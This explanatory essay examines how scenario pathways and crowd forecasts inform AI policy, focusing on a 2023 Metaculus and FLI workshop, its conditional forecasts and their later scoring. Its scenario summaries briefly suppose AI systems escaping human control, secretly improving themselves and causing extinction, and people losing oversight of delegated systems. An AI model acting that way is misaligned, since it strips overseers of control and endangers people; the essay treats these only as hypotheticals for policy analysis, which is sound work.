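# Using Scenario Pathways and Crowd Forecasts to Assess AI Policy Options: Strengths and Limits

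## Scenarios, forecasting platforms and conditional questions

Scenario planning and probabilistic forecasting are two ways to think about the future before choosing a policy. Scenario planners write several accounts of how the coming years could go and ask how a policy would fare in each. Forecasters assign a probability to a precisely worded event and later check whether it happened. Since 2023, several organisations have combined the two methods to assess policies on artificial intelligence (AI). They describe possible futures, then ask subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts how likely an outcome is if a government adopts a policy and if it does not. These estimates are appealing because AI policy has few precedents to learn from. How useful they are depends on the methods used to produce them, most of which predate the current interest in AI.

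### Scenario planning

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) traces scenario planning to American preparations for nuclear war. Nobody had fought such a war, so planners had no past cases for estimating the odds. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation founded by the US Air Force, tried to calculate a strategy anyway. The solution from its first model was a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers that carried no bombs. Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, proposed that planners write imaginary case histories and learn from those.

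Businesses later adopted the method and made it more systematic. Planners choose two very important uncertainties that nobody can resolve in advance, then combine the extremes of each to get four futures. They work backwards from each future and ask what would have had to happen to produce it. The result is a scenario pathway, which is a described future together with the developments that lead to it.

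One example is *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. The scenarios vary by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones control development, which gives four combinations. The drivers and indicators below are adapted from CFG's material. An indicator is a measurable development that would show the world moving toward one scenario rather than another. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

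| Future | A driver | An indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, centralised | AI systems speed up research at a single developer | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Fast, decentralised | AI systems speed up research at several rival developers | The US and Chinese governments have each launched AI projects of more than $10 billion |
| Gradual, centralised | A few firms own the chips and data centres that others need | The United States restricts open-weight models |
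| Gradual, decentralised | Developers run short of good training data | Small, cheap models run on phones and laptops without a connection |

None of the four scenarios comes with a probability. Scenario planners choose futures that are plausible and that challenge assumptions, and a good set includes possibilities that extrapolating from the present would miss. A reader who sees four futures side by side can easily assume that each has a 25% chance, but nothing in the method supports that.

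CFG's researchers went beyond the two-by-two grid and used a technique called morphological analysis. They listed 25 factors, cut the list to nine, and gave each of the nine a yes-or-no value, which produced 512 possible combinations. They then removed combinations that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. They left out futures in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse. They say they did this because misuse was more relevant to policy, not because such futures are unlikely. That choice is sensible for stress-testing a policy, but it means that the share of scenarios in which misuse occurs can't be used to judge how likely misuse is.

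Scoblic and Tetlock see two difficulties with using scenarios alone. A set of scenarios that ranges from triumph to collapse may leave a policymaker with no idea what to do first. Detailed stories also seem more likely than sparse ones, although each added detail makes a story less likely. For example, people may judge a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait to be more probable than a war with China from any cause, though it can't be, because the second includes the first.

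### Forecasting platforms

A forecasting platform is a website that collects probability forecasts from many people, combines them, and scores them once the answer is known. One of the best known is Metaculus, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started. Its users state probabilities directly rather than trading shares as they would on a prediction market.

A forecasting question should pass what forecasters call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future perfectly should be able to answer it without asking what it means. "When will the United States collapse?" fails this test. Metaculus suggests asking instead what score the United States will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. As written, the table's indicator about small models on phones would also fail, because it doesn't specify how capable the models must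 be or how many people must use them. Platforms resolve a question, or decide how it turned out, by following its written rules. If the evidence about what happened is too unclear, Metaculus resolves the question as ambiguous and doesn't score any forecasts on it.

Each forecaster then gives a probability, and the platform combines them into a crowd forecast. Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Extreme answers affect a median less than a mean. If five people say 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90%, the median is 20%, while the mean is 31%. Combining forecasts helps because people have different information and make different mistakes, which partly cancel unless the whole group leans the same way.

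The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a forecast of 70%:

- If the event happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.
- If it does not, the score is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49.

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Some publications, including several on the tournaments described below, add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. Comparing scores from different sources therefore requires checking which method each one uses.

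The Brier score squares errors to encourage honest forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule, under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% can expect to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. By saying 100%, they can expect 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Statisticians call a rule "proper" when honest reporting gives the best expected score, as it does here. A forecaster's skill can be judged only over many questions, because even a good 70% forecast looks bad three times in ten.

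### The intelligence tournaments of 2011 to 2015

Much of the evidence that crowds can forecast political events comes from four annual tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research funder within the US intelligence community. Five university teams competed for the lowest Brier score, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the project collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions from thousands of volunteers. They credit the wins to finding talented people, training them in probability, putting them in teams, grouping the best together, and combining the forecasts well. Their formula averaged forecasts on the scale of log odds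 and then usually pushed the result toward 0% or 100%, on the reasoning that several people who each say 70% for different reasons jointly know more than any one of them. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Each year the project labelled its most accurate 2% "superforecasters", and roughly 70% of them kept that status the following year, compared with the 2% or so expected from luck alone.

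The tournaments support a claim about groups and ways of combining their judgments, but they don't show that a superforecaster beats a specialist at the specialist's own subject. Scoblic and Tetlock write that the top performers scored 30% better than career CIA analysts who had access to classified information. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since clarified that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. In Kokotajlo's account, the comparison is with a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where professional analysts traded.

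The questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers picked ones that could reasonably be given a probability between 10% and 90%. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. But Scoblic and Tetlock say that at three to five years even the best forecasters become increasingly hard to tell from random guessers, and Kokotajlo describes geopolitical events as somewhat predictable up to about two years ahead. He adds that the data are not direct evidence of how predictable advanced AI is. A forecaster's good record over nine months is some reason to prefer their judgment about 2035 to someone else's, but it is weak evidence that the judgment is accurate.

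### Conditional questions

A choice between policies depends on how likely an outcome is if a policy goes ahead and how likely it is if the policy does not. A conditional forecast estimates the probability of an outcome, A, if another event, the condition B, happens. This is written P(A | B), the probability of A given B.

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which forecasters estimate the probability of an outcome both if a condition is met and if it is not. The condition is called the "parent" question and the outcome is called the "child". In the launch example, the parent was whether Microsoft's Bing would have 5% of the search engine market by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The crowd put the probability of Alphabet's fall at 56% if Bing reached 5% and at 44% if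 it did not.

The two branches combine into an overall probability once there is also a forecast for the parent:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × (1 − P(B))

Suppose the crowd thought Bing had a 20% chance of reaching 5%. The overall probability of Alphabet's fall would be 0.56 × 0.20 + 0.44 × 0.80 = 0.464, or about 46%. Whatever the chance for Bing, the overall probability must lie between 44% and 56%. Organisers can use this range as a check. If the same people put the overall probability at 30%, at least one of their numbers is wrong. Crowd medians can fail the check even when every individual is consistent, because different people may answer each question and medians, unlike averages, need not add up.

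The pair of conditional questions shows how forecasters think two events are connected. Two people can agree on the probability of each event but disagree about the link between them. But the 12-point gap between the branches is not an estimate of how Bing's growth would affect Alphabet, because a third factor could influence both.

Once the parent question resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch that did not happen and scores nobody on it. If Bing stays below 5%, for example, only the 44% forecast is scored. This is a problem for policy work because governments are often unlikely to adopt the options under discussion. If each of twenty proposed laws has a 5% chance of passing, only about one of the twenty "if it passes" forecasts will be scored. Forecasters therefore have little to gain from thinking hard about such questions, and readers never find out whether the other nineteen forecasts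 were any good.

### Joining the two methods

In 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasting questions, because scenarios are too broad to guide a decision and a single forecasting question is too narrow. For example, a crowd can estimate the chance that Vladimir Putin leaves office within two years, but that estimate leaves open what his departure would mean for relations with the United States. They suggest using several long-term scenarios to develop a "question cluster", a set of short-term, resolvable questions. The forecasts on these questions together indicate which scenario the world seems to be approaching.

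One example uses four futures for China in 2050 from a RAND study: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. A cluster of questions for "Triumphant China" might include whether China would control the Taiwanese-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether Chinese growth would exceed 10% in 2023, and when China's state television network would draw a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America. A rise from 10% to 20% in the forecast probability that China would control the island would matter to the US Navy immediately, but strategy would need rethinking only if forecasts across the whole cluster moved the same way.

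Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements. Scoblic and Tetlock think question clusters improve on these lists. Exact wording leaves no room for argument about what counts as "large". A varied set keeps analysts from fixing on one sign, and questions that could disprove a scenario counter the habit of seeing confirmation everywhere. The advantage they stress most is that a forecast can change before the event happens.

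The argument is good, but the article illustrates it without testing it. Forecasters who answered the Itu Aba question would have received their scores by January 2021. But the claim that Chinese control of the island points more to a triumphant China than to a merely ascendant one is also a judgment, and nobody can score it until around 2050. The cluster therefore replaces one unanswerable question with several answerable ones and an assumption about how they bear on it.

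RAND and Metaculus have since turned the idea into a procedure, described in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman. A team breaks each scenario into drivers and observable signals, then turns the signals into forecasting questions. It keeps the questions with the highest value of information, meaning those whose answers should most change a forecast on the larger issue, and feeds the resulting forecasts back into the scenarios. RAND ran its own crowd forecasting platform from 2024 to 2026 and now offers this combined method as a service.

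Exercises that compare policies add a step for naming the options. The steps usually follow the order below, illustrated with an invented example whose thresholds come from CFG's definitions.

1. **Scenarios.** The organisers write a few scenario pathways. In one of them, powerful open-weight models spread and criminals use them for attacks on a large scale.
2. **Indicators.** They pick developments that would show this future approaching. "Open models get powerful" is too vague. "Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations" will do, provided that developers disclose how much computation they used or outsiders can estimate it.
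3. **Policy options.** They choose what to compare, for instance a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, that restricts the development of models above a set threshold.
4. **Conditional questions.** They ask for two probabilities: that misuse of AI causes more than $100 billion in damage by a given date if the agreement is in force, and that it does so if there is no agreement.
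5. **Forecasts.** Participants answer and give their reasons. In many exercises they also read one another's arguments and revise before the organisers take the median.
6. **Report.** The organisers publish the probabilities with the reasoning behind them and name the indicators to watch. In the RAND and Metaculus version they return to the scenarios whenever a question resolves in a way that upsets an assumption.

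## The 2023 Metaculus and Future of Life Institute workshop on AI policy

In the spring of 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) applied most of these steps to a set of AI policies. FLI is a non-profit that funds research on risks from powerful technologies and campaigns for rules on AI. The organisers wanted to begin identifying, in numbers, the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. This is the risk that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. About 20 people attended the two-day AI Pathways workshop. They forecast which policies the US government would adopt, and how likely certain developments were with and without those policies. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reported the results that May.

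AI policy was getting a lot of attention at the time. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that gathered more than 25,000 signatures in five weeks. Its signatories wanted developers to halt the largest and riskiest AI experiments for at least six months.

Metaculus had used part of the workshop's method before. According to Dempsey's *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, the company had recruited more than 30 Pro Forecasters, whom it selects and pays based on their track records, after Russia invaded Ukraine. It had also combined their judgments with those of subject-matter experts in a report on AI and nuclear weapons in US-China relations. AI Pathways added scenarios and a comparison of policies.

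### Four futures for 2030

The organisers wrote four descriptions of the world in 2030 based on two uncertainties. The first was how quickly AI would go from useful to far more capable than people, known as "takeoff", and, relatedly, whether one system or several would lead. The second was whether AI companies and countries would cooperate or compete.

- In "The Pause Perdures", society has decided not to build AI much more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023. Laws, institutions and social norms enforce the limit.
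- In "Gatekeeper", an international non-governmental organisation controls a single system that is arguably superintelligent. The system does research for the public good and supports a global agreement against building rivals.
- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build many powerful systems. People benefit at first, then delegate so many decisions that nobody knows what the systems are doing or why. By 2030 the human population is falling sharply, and few people are aware of it.
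- In "Crash on Takeoff", a cautious developer builds artificial general intelligence by 2026 and keeps it under control. In 2028 another company secretly uses a less constrained system to help improve itself, and by 2030 humanity is extinct.

The participants who worked on the pause scenario also wrote a pathway to it. In 2026, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries, partly with fabricated audio and video. Resignations follow, and the publicity creates support for international limits. The United States proposes a treaty against training runs above roughly 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. China resists, then signs in exchange for access to AI chips. Governments require technology in the chips that lets them track use and shut machines down remotely. Chip tracking and a US-China treaty became forecasting questions at the workshop.

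The four scenarios assume that cooperation turns out better than competition. People stay in charge in the two with cooperation, while the two with competition end in extinction or a shrinking population. No scenario has companies competing with reasonably good results, or governments cooperating on a bad policy. Anyone looking for ways to steer between these four futures will therefore tend to choose policies that slow or restrict AI. Participants also did not think the scenarios were equally likely. They put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 at 2%.

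### From indicators to questions

The organisers asked the experts which developments would push the world toward each scenario. The organisers ranked these indicators by importance, took the top twenty or so, and looked for relevant US government policies or joint actions by leading AI companies. They then wrote questions about those policies and actions. Aldred doesn't list the indicators, so an outsider can't tell how the ranking shaped the choice of policies.

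Participants worked in teams that mixed technical experts, policy experts and at least one Pro Forecaster. Most of the questions had one of two forms:

- How likely is a policy if some event happens, and how likely is it if the event does not happen? The policy might be a limit on computing power, and the event an accident that alarms the public.
- How likely is a dangerous development if a policy is in place, and how likely is it if the policy is not?

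Forecasts of whether an accident would lead to a policy are useful to people drafting legislation, since a bill that has no chance today may be worth having ready. People choosing between bills need forecasts of what each would change. The two forms can also be linked into a chain from an accident to a policy to an outcome. Aldred gives parts of several such chains, but none extends as far as existential risk.

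### What participants expected governments and companies to do

Participants thought most of the policies were unlikely. The figures below are medians for Pro Forecasters and experts combined. "Compute" means computing power, and an API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, including to an AI model.

| Development | Deadline | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
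| Restrictions on compute capacity | 2027 | 15% |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs | 2026 | 15% |
| Enforced firmware updates that track the use of chips | 2028 | 7% |
| API restrictions on language models | 2027 | 7% |
| API restrictions together with export controls on models | 2027 | 5% |
| US-China treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs | 2030 | 16% |
| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to constrain development or deployment | 2027 | 50% |

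They were much more hopeful about a joint statement by companies than about any law. They gave OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each about a 25% chance of publicly opposing an AI race by 2025, compared with 8.5% for the US president and 5% for the Chinese president.

Participants thought an AI accident would make legislation more likely, though still unlikely to arrive by 2025. They put the chance of US compute restrictions by that year at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first and at 10% if it did not. They repeatedly argued that a warning shot could win support for proposals that were outside the mainstream at the time of the workshop.

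A moderate catastrophe here means a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that leads at least one senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to make a public statement of concern. Heads of state and cabinet members all count as senior officials, and the definition sets no minimum for deaths or damage. A worried remark from one British minister about a spate of AI-assisted fraud might be enough, if fraud counts as a disaster. This broad definition helps explain how participants could put a moderate catastrophe by 2030 at 80% and a global one at 2%. It also makes the 30% estimate harder to use, because the condition covers both events that would alarm Congress and events it would barely notice.

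### API restrictions and self-improving agents

The workshop's best-known result concerns Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which had come out weeks earlier. Each program puts a language model inside a "wrapper", ordinary code that lets the model set itself tasks and act on them. Some people worried about recursive self-improvement, in which such an agent improves its own wrapper, then uses the better version to improve it further. API restrictions would stop models from sending requests to themselves in this way.

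Participants put the probability of this kind of self-improvement at 90% without API restrictions and 67% with them. They also considered export controls, which would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a model above a stated capability level. They put the probability at 60% with both policies and 90% with only one or neither. Aldred concludes that raising the chance of API restrictions is "potentially a high impact intervention" for anyone who worries about self-improving agents.

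The gap of 23 points is large, but API restrictions had only a 7% chance of adoption. The overall probability of self-improvement is therefore

0.90 × 0.93 + 0.67 × 0.07 = 0.884,

or about 88%. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of API restrictions from 7% to 17%, which would be a remarkable success. The overall probability becomes

0.90 × 0.83 + 0.67 × 0.17 = 0.861.

The campaign has lowered the probability of self-improvement by 2.3 points, assuming that the restrictions account for the whole gap between 90% and 67%, which a pair of conditional forecasts cannot establish. This is the relevant figure for a campaigner or funder, who can only make the policy somewhat more likely. The full 23 points would be relevant to a legislator who could pass the policy tomorrow.

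The figure of 67% also needs care, since it is easy to read as the probability under API restrictions alone. It is actually the probability across every future in which API restrictions exist, with or without export controls. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance and both policies together a 5% chance. So five out of every seven futures with API restrictions, or about 71%, have export controls as well. In those futures the probability of self-improvement is 60%. For the average across all seven to come out at 67%, the other two must have a higher probability, x:

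(5 × 0.60 + 2 × x) / 7 = 0.67, which gives x = 0.845.

| Policies in place | Probability of this combination | Probability of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No API restrictions | 93% | 90% |
| API restrictions without export controls | 2% | about 84% (implied) |
| API restrictions and export controls | 5% | 60% |

On these figures, API restrictions alone are associated with a drop of only about 6 points, from 90% to 84%. Most of the apparent benefit is in scenarios that also have export controls on models. That should matter when deciding where to put effort, because export controls are the more controversial of the two policies. Participants noted that they could hamper open-source development.

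The 84% does not deserve much weight, because it is calculated from a difference of two percentage points and rounding alone could change it substantially. If the chance of API restrictions was 7.5% and the chance of both policies 4.5%, the same calculation gives about 78%. If they were 6.5% and 5.5%, it gives more than 100%, which is impossible. The forecasts are also medians, possibly from different sets of people, so they may not be consistent with one another. Some participants may have answered the API question as though no other policy would pass. If 67% was the figure for API restrictions alone, the average over all futures with API restrictions would be 62%.

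The participants' forecasts are consistent in one respect. The pair of forecasts for both policies together gives an overall probability of 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.885, almost exactly the 0.884 from the pair for API restrictions, which is good agreement for a small group working quickly.

### Links that don't meet

Two other sets of forecasts are less consistent with each other. Participants expected compute restrictions to slightly increase the number of companies at the frontier, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more compute. They put the chance of more than ten actors at the forefront in 2030 at 68% with restrictions and 51% without, so the overall probability must be at least 51%. But their median estimate of the number of actors at the forefront of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, was 4, with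 an upper quartile of 7. If these figures describe a probability distribution, the chance of more than seven actors, and therefore of more than ten, is at most 25%. The two questions may have concerned different dates, since transformative AI might not arrive in 2030, and different people may have answered them. Even so, a reader can't tell from these figures whether participants expected few or many leading developers.

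The forecasts on compute restrictions are only just compatible. The 15% chance of restrictions by 2027 has to be at least as high as the chance by 2025. Given the 30% and 10% above, this means that participants could have put a moderate catastrophe before 2025 at no more than 25%:

0.30 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.15.

A figure of 25% would leave no probability for restrictions adopted between 2025 and 2027. Yet participants put the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 at 80%. If the yearly risk were steady, that would imply a chance of about a third by the start of 2025, which is already too high. To be consistent, participants would have needed to expect much of the danger to come later, as AI improved, which would have been reasonable.

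The outcomes in the questions also differ from the risk that the organisers wanted to reduce. Aldred writes that participants were most optimistic about API restrictions and export controls. But the published forecasts relate those policies to self-improving agents, and the hardware policies to the number of frontier companies. The group that discussed compute restrictions thought they would slow AI progress and that this would probably outweigh any harm from a closer race, but it gave no probability for that benefit. The published numbers can't be used to rank the policies because they lack a common measure.

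The forecasts allow a rough bound on how much wrapper self-improvement matters. Participants put the probability of a global catastrophe from AI by 2030 at 2% and of self-improvement at about 88%. Even if every catastrophe involved self-improving agents, the chance of catastrophe given self-improvement would be at most 0.02 / 0.884, or 2.3%. The forecasts therefore imply that this kind of self-improvement would nearly always occur without a global catastrophe by 2030. If that 2.3% stayed fixed, a campaign that lowered the probability of self-improvement by 2.3 points would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.05 points. That could still be worth a lot, since a catastrophe on this definition kills around 800 million people or more. But it is much less striking than a fall from 90% to 67%, and a decision maker would need this figure to compare API restrictions with other options.

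### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Aldred tells readers to treat the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience, and not as being fully authoritative". Resilience means how well a forecast would hold up if the forecasters learned more or thought for longer. The warning is fair, mainly because only five or six people on average answered each question.

If five people judged the chance of compute restrictions after a catastrophe to be 5%, 10%, 30%, 40% and 60%, the median would be 30%. If someone who thought 5% had attended the workshop instead of the person who said 40%, the median would be 10%. Replacing one participant would have removed the entire difference between the forecasts with and without a catastrophe.

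Who attends matters especially when the subject is AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023 with two groups of 11 people, one sceptical about AI risk and one concerned. The groups' median probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI were roughly 20 percentage points apart. A team of five drawn mostly from one group could easily give different answers from a team drawn mostly from the other, and readers could not tell from either team's answers that the selection of members had determined them.

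Mixing Pro Forecasters with experts was nevertheless a sensible choice. Experts can explain what a chip's firmware is able to record, while practised forecasters are more likely to ask how often Congress passes any technology law within four years. But the published medians combine both groups' forecasts, so readers can't see whether the groups disagreed, as they may well have. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters generally gave lower estimates than experts, and the groups disagreed most on questions about AI, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. In a mixed team of five or six people, the median partly depends on how many of each group were included.

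Another strength of the design was that participants discussed their reasons. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* argues that crowd forecasts often fail to persuade academics, journalists and executives because they come without sources, models or base rates. Aldred reports some of the workshop's reasoning, such as the idea that a warning shot makes new policies possible. But he gives no reasons for the API forecasts, on which the main conclusion rests. A policymaker who wonders why self-improvement would still be 67% likely under a ban can't find out whether participants expected evasion, weak enforcement, or agents running on open models outside the reach of American law. Each would call for a different fix to the policy.

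Many of the questions are also defined less precisely than a forecasting platform would normally allow. Aldred gives no deadline for recursive self-improvement and doesn't say how much an agent must improve. An agent that rewrites its own instructions and does slightly better on the next task might count, in which case 90% is easy to believe and not very alarming. If the improvements have to compound until the agent far outperforms its original version, 90% is an extraordinary claim. Aldred also defines "meaningful policy action" as action that non-trivially reduces existential risk, so nobody can decide whether it has happened without first determining whether the policy reduces that risk.

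FLI had public views on AI policy and its policy team helped write the scenarios, so its involvement may have biased the exercise. In *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief published on 12 April, FLI proposed regulating access to compute, having chip firmware alert regulators to unauthorised training runs, and preventing and tracking leaks of AI models. The workshop's compute restrictions, firmware updates and export controls closely resemble these proposals. The brief also recommended independent audits, legal liability for harm and more money for safety research, but Aldred reports no forecasts on these.

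The answers don't look like advocacy. Participants gave FLI's preferred hardware policies little chance of adoption, and one of the policies that came out best, API restrictions, was not among the brief's seven recommendations. An organiser's views are more likely to have shaped which policies and harms participants considered. Nobody asked, for instance, how much export controls on models would hold back research or reduce competition, and a policy can look good when only one of its effects is measured.

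Aldred mentions no plan to score participants. By contrast, Metaculus ran 111 questions on AI progress that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, enough for *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) to analyze the forecasts' accuracy. The workshop's forecasts that specify dates, such as those on reporting rules and treaties, can in principle be checked the same way. The 67% forecast can be checked only if API restrictions pass, which participants gave a 7% chance.

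Anthony Aguirre, who helped start both FLI and Metaculus, has given a reason to value such work even if the numbers are weak. In an interview with Filan (2025), he said that Metaculus had been of "surprisingly little" use to FLI. In his view, whether something is 70% or 80% likely hardly ever changes a decision. He did find value in working out what one needs to know to make the decision and turning that into precise questions. He allowed for exceptions, such as the difference between 1% and 10%, or between a 30% and a 70% chance of human-level AI by a given date.

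That is a reasonable defence of forecasting workshops in general, and the 20 participants may have learned a good deal. It is a weaker defence of the published results, because the questions are their least finished part. Aldred summarises most of them in a phrase and leaves out the rules for resolving them. Another group therefore could not put the same questions to fifty people and see whether they gave similar answers, which would have been the easiest way to deal with the small samples.

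### After the workshop

Metaculus described AI Pathways as a continuing project and planned the next workshop for June 2023, with more to follow. There is no public sign that any of these took place. The reasons are unclear, but Metaculus lost people who had worked on the first workshop. Aldred thanks, among others, Lawrence Phillips and Dan Schwarz, who was then Metaculus' chief technology officer according to FutureSearch. The Lifeboat Foundation notes that the two founded FutureSearch, a company that uses AI for research and forecasting, in August 2023.

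Metaculus kept working on parts of the method. Williams's announcements for the company include a "Conditional Cup" for linked forecasts and a tournament on Chinese AI chips in support of a policy institute. The name AI Pathways also reappeared on a separate project. The Foresight Institute's *Two New AI Futures Mapped Out* introduces two scenarios for 2035, along with Metaculus questions about their milestones and a $5,000 prize pool for the best comments. The institute wants to give people concrete futures to criticise and test, and presents the scenarios as neither predictions nor endorsements.

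## AI forecasts of 2022 and 2023 compared with events

By October 2026, enough time had passed to check several of the workshop's forecasts. Two larger exercises help show whether its participants' mistakes were unusual: a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, and a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. In both, most participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. That is a problem for policy work because many forecasts about policies depend on how soon powerful AI arrives.

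### The workshop's record so far

The verdicts below are based on the wording of Aldred's short summaries of the questions. "By 2025" means before 1 January 2025, and the same rule applies to later years.

| Forecast | Median | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | An executive order of October 2023 required it; the next president revoked the order in January 2025 | Yes, though short-lived |
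| Open-source equal of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 | Yes |
| Both candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | Kamala Harris mentioned it briefly; Donald Trump did not take it up | No |
| US president publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 | 8.5% | President Biden's policy was to keep the American lead | No |
| Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis publicly oppose an AI race by 2025 | About 25% each | Both signed a statement on extinction risk that does not mention racing | Disputed |
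| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Sixteen companies made a conditional commitment in May 2024 | Disputed |
| US compute restrictions by 2025 | 30% after a moderate catastrophe, 10% otherwise | No restrictions | No, but it is unclear which forecast to score |
| Moderate AI catastrophe by 2030 | 80% | Ministers have condemned AI incidents that may or may not be disasters | Disputed |

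The reporting rule was the biggest surprise. Less than six months after Aldred's report, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Department of Commerce to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel developers to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

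The 15% forecast was poor if the question was whether the United States would introduce such a rule before 2026, but good if the rule still had to be in force at the deadline. Later laws do little to change this. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which is different from reporting each large training run. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the workshop's questions were about US policy.

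Participants may have been thinking mainly of Congress, which passed no such law. A president can impose a reporting rule without Congress, and the next president can remove it just as easily. A forecast of whether a policy will be adopted by some date doesn't cover how long the policy will last, and one that lasts a year may do little about a risk expected in 2030.

Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B performed roughly as well as GPT-4 in the company's own tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a stronger reasoning model, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Some definitions of "open source" also require the training data, which neither company released. But the workshop participants were worried about powerful models spreading, and anyone can download these two, so "yes" seems the right answer.

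The joint commitment is harder to judge. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, which hardly constrains development. Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, went further in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This fits Aldred's wording, since it is a joint commitment to constrain development or deployment. But each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can enforce the promise. Someone who wanted to know whether the leading companies would agree to slow down would probably say that they did not do so in Seoul.

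Aldred's definition of a moderate catastrophe requires a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to have publicly voiced concern about a "disaster", but it doesn't define that word. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some children. Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, publicly condemned it. As a cabinet minister of a permanent member, she counts as a senior official, and her statement certainly expressed concern. The 80% forecast was therefore correct if the images amount to a "disaster", which is a matter of opinion. If a disaster requires deaths or large-scale damage, the question is still open and can't resolve as "no" until 2030.

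The same ambiguity affects the forecast on compute restrictions. The United States limits which countries can buy advanced chips, but by 2025 it had not limited how much computing power a developer may use in training. Participants gave such a limit a 30% chance if a moderate catastrophe happened before then and a 10% chance if none did. Because nobody can say whether one happened, their Brier score could be either 0.09 or 0.01, both of which are good.

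That leaves four forecasts clear enough to score:

- **Reporting of training runs:** (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225
- **Open-source equal of GPT-4:** (0.45 − 1)² = 0.3025
- **AI in the presidential debate:** (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16
- **US president against racing:** (0.085 − 0)² = 0.007

The average is 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. But if the question required the reporting rule to be in force at the end of 2025, its score falls to 0.0225 and the average to 0.12, so whether the group looks fairly skilled depends on how one question is read. Even if every question were unambiguous, four questions would show very little about the group's skill. If the true chance of a reporting rule was 15%, a forecaster who gave that probability would still have received the bad score about one time in seven.

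The disputed joint commitment wouldn't help either, because a 50% forecast gets the same score whatever happens.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a larger sample. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 169 people (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) took part from June to October 2022. They answered questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

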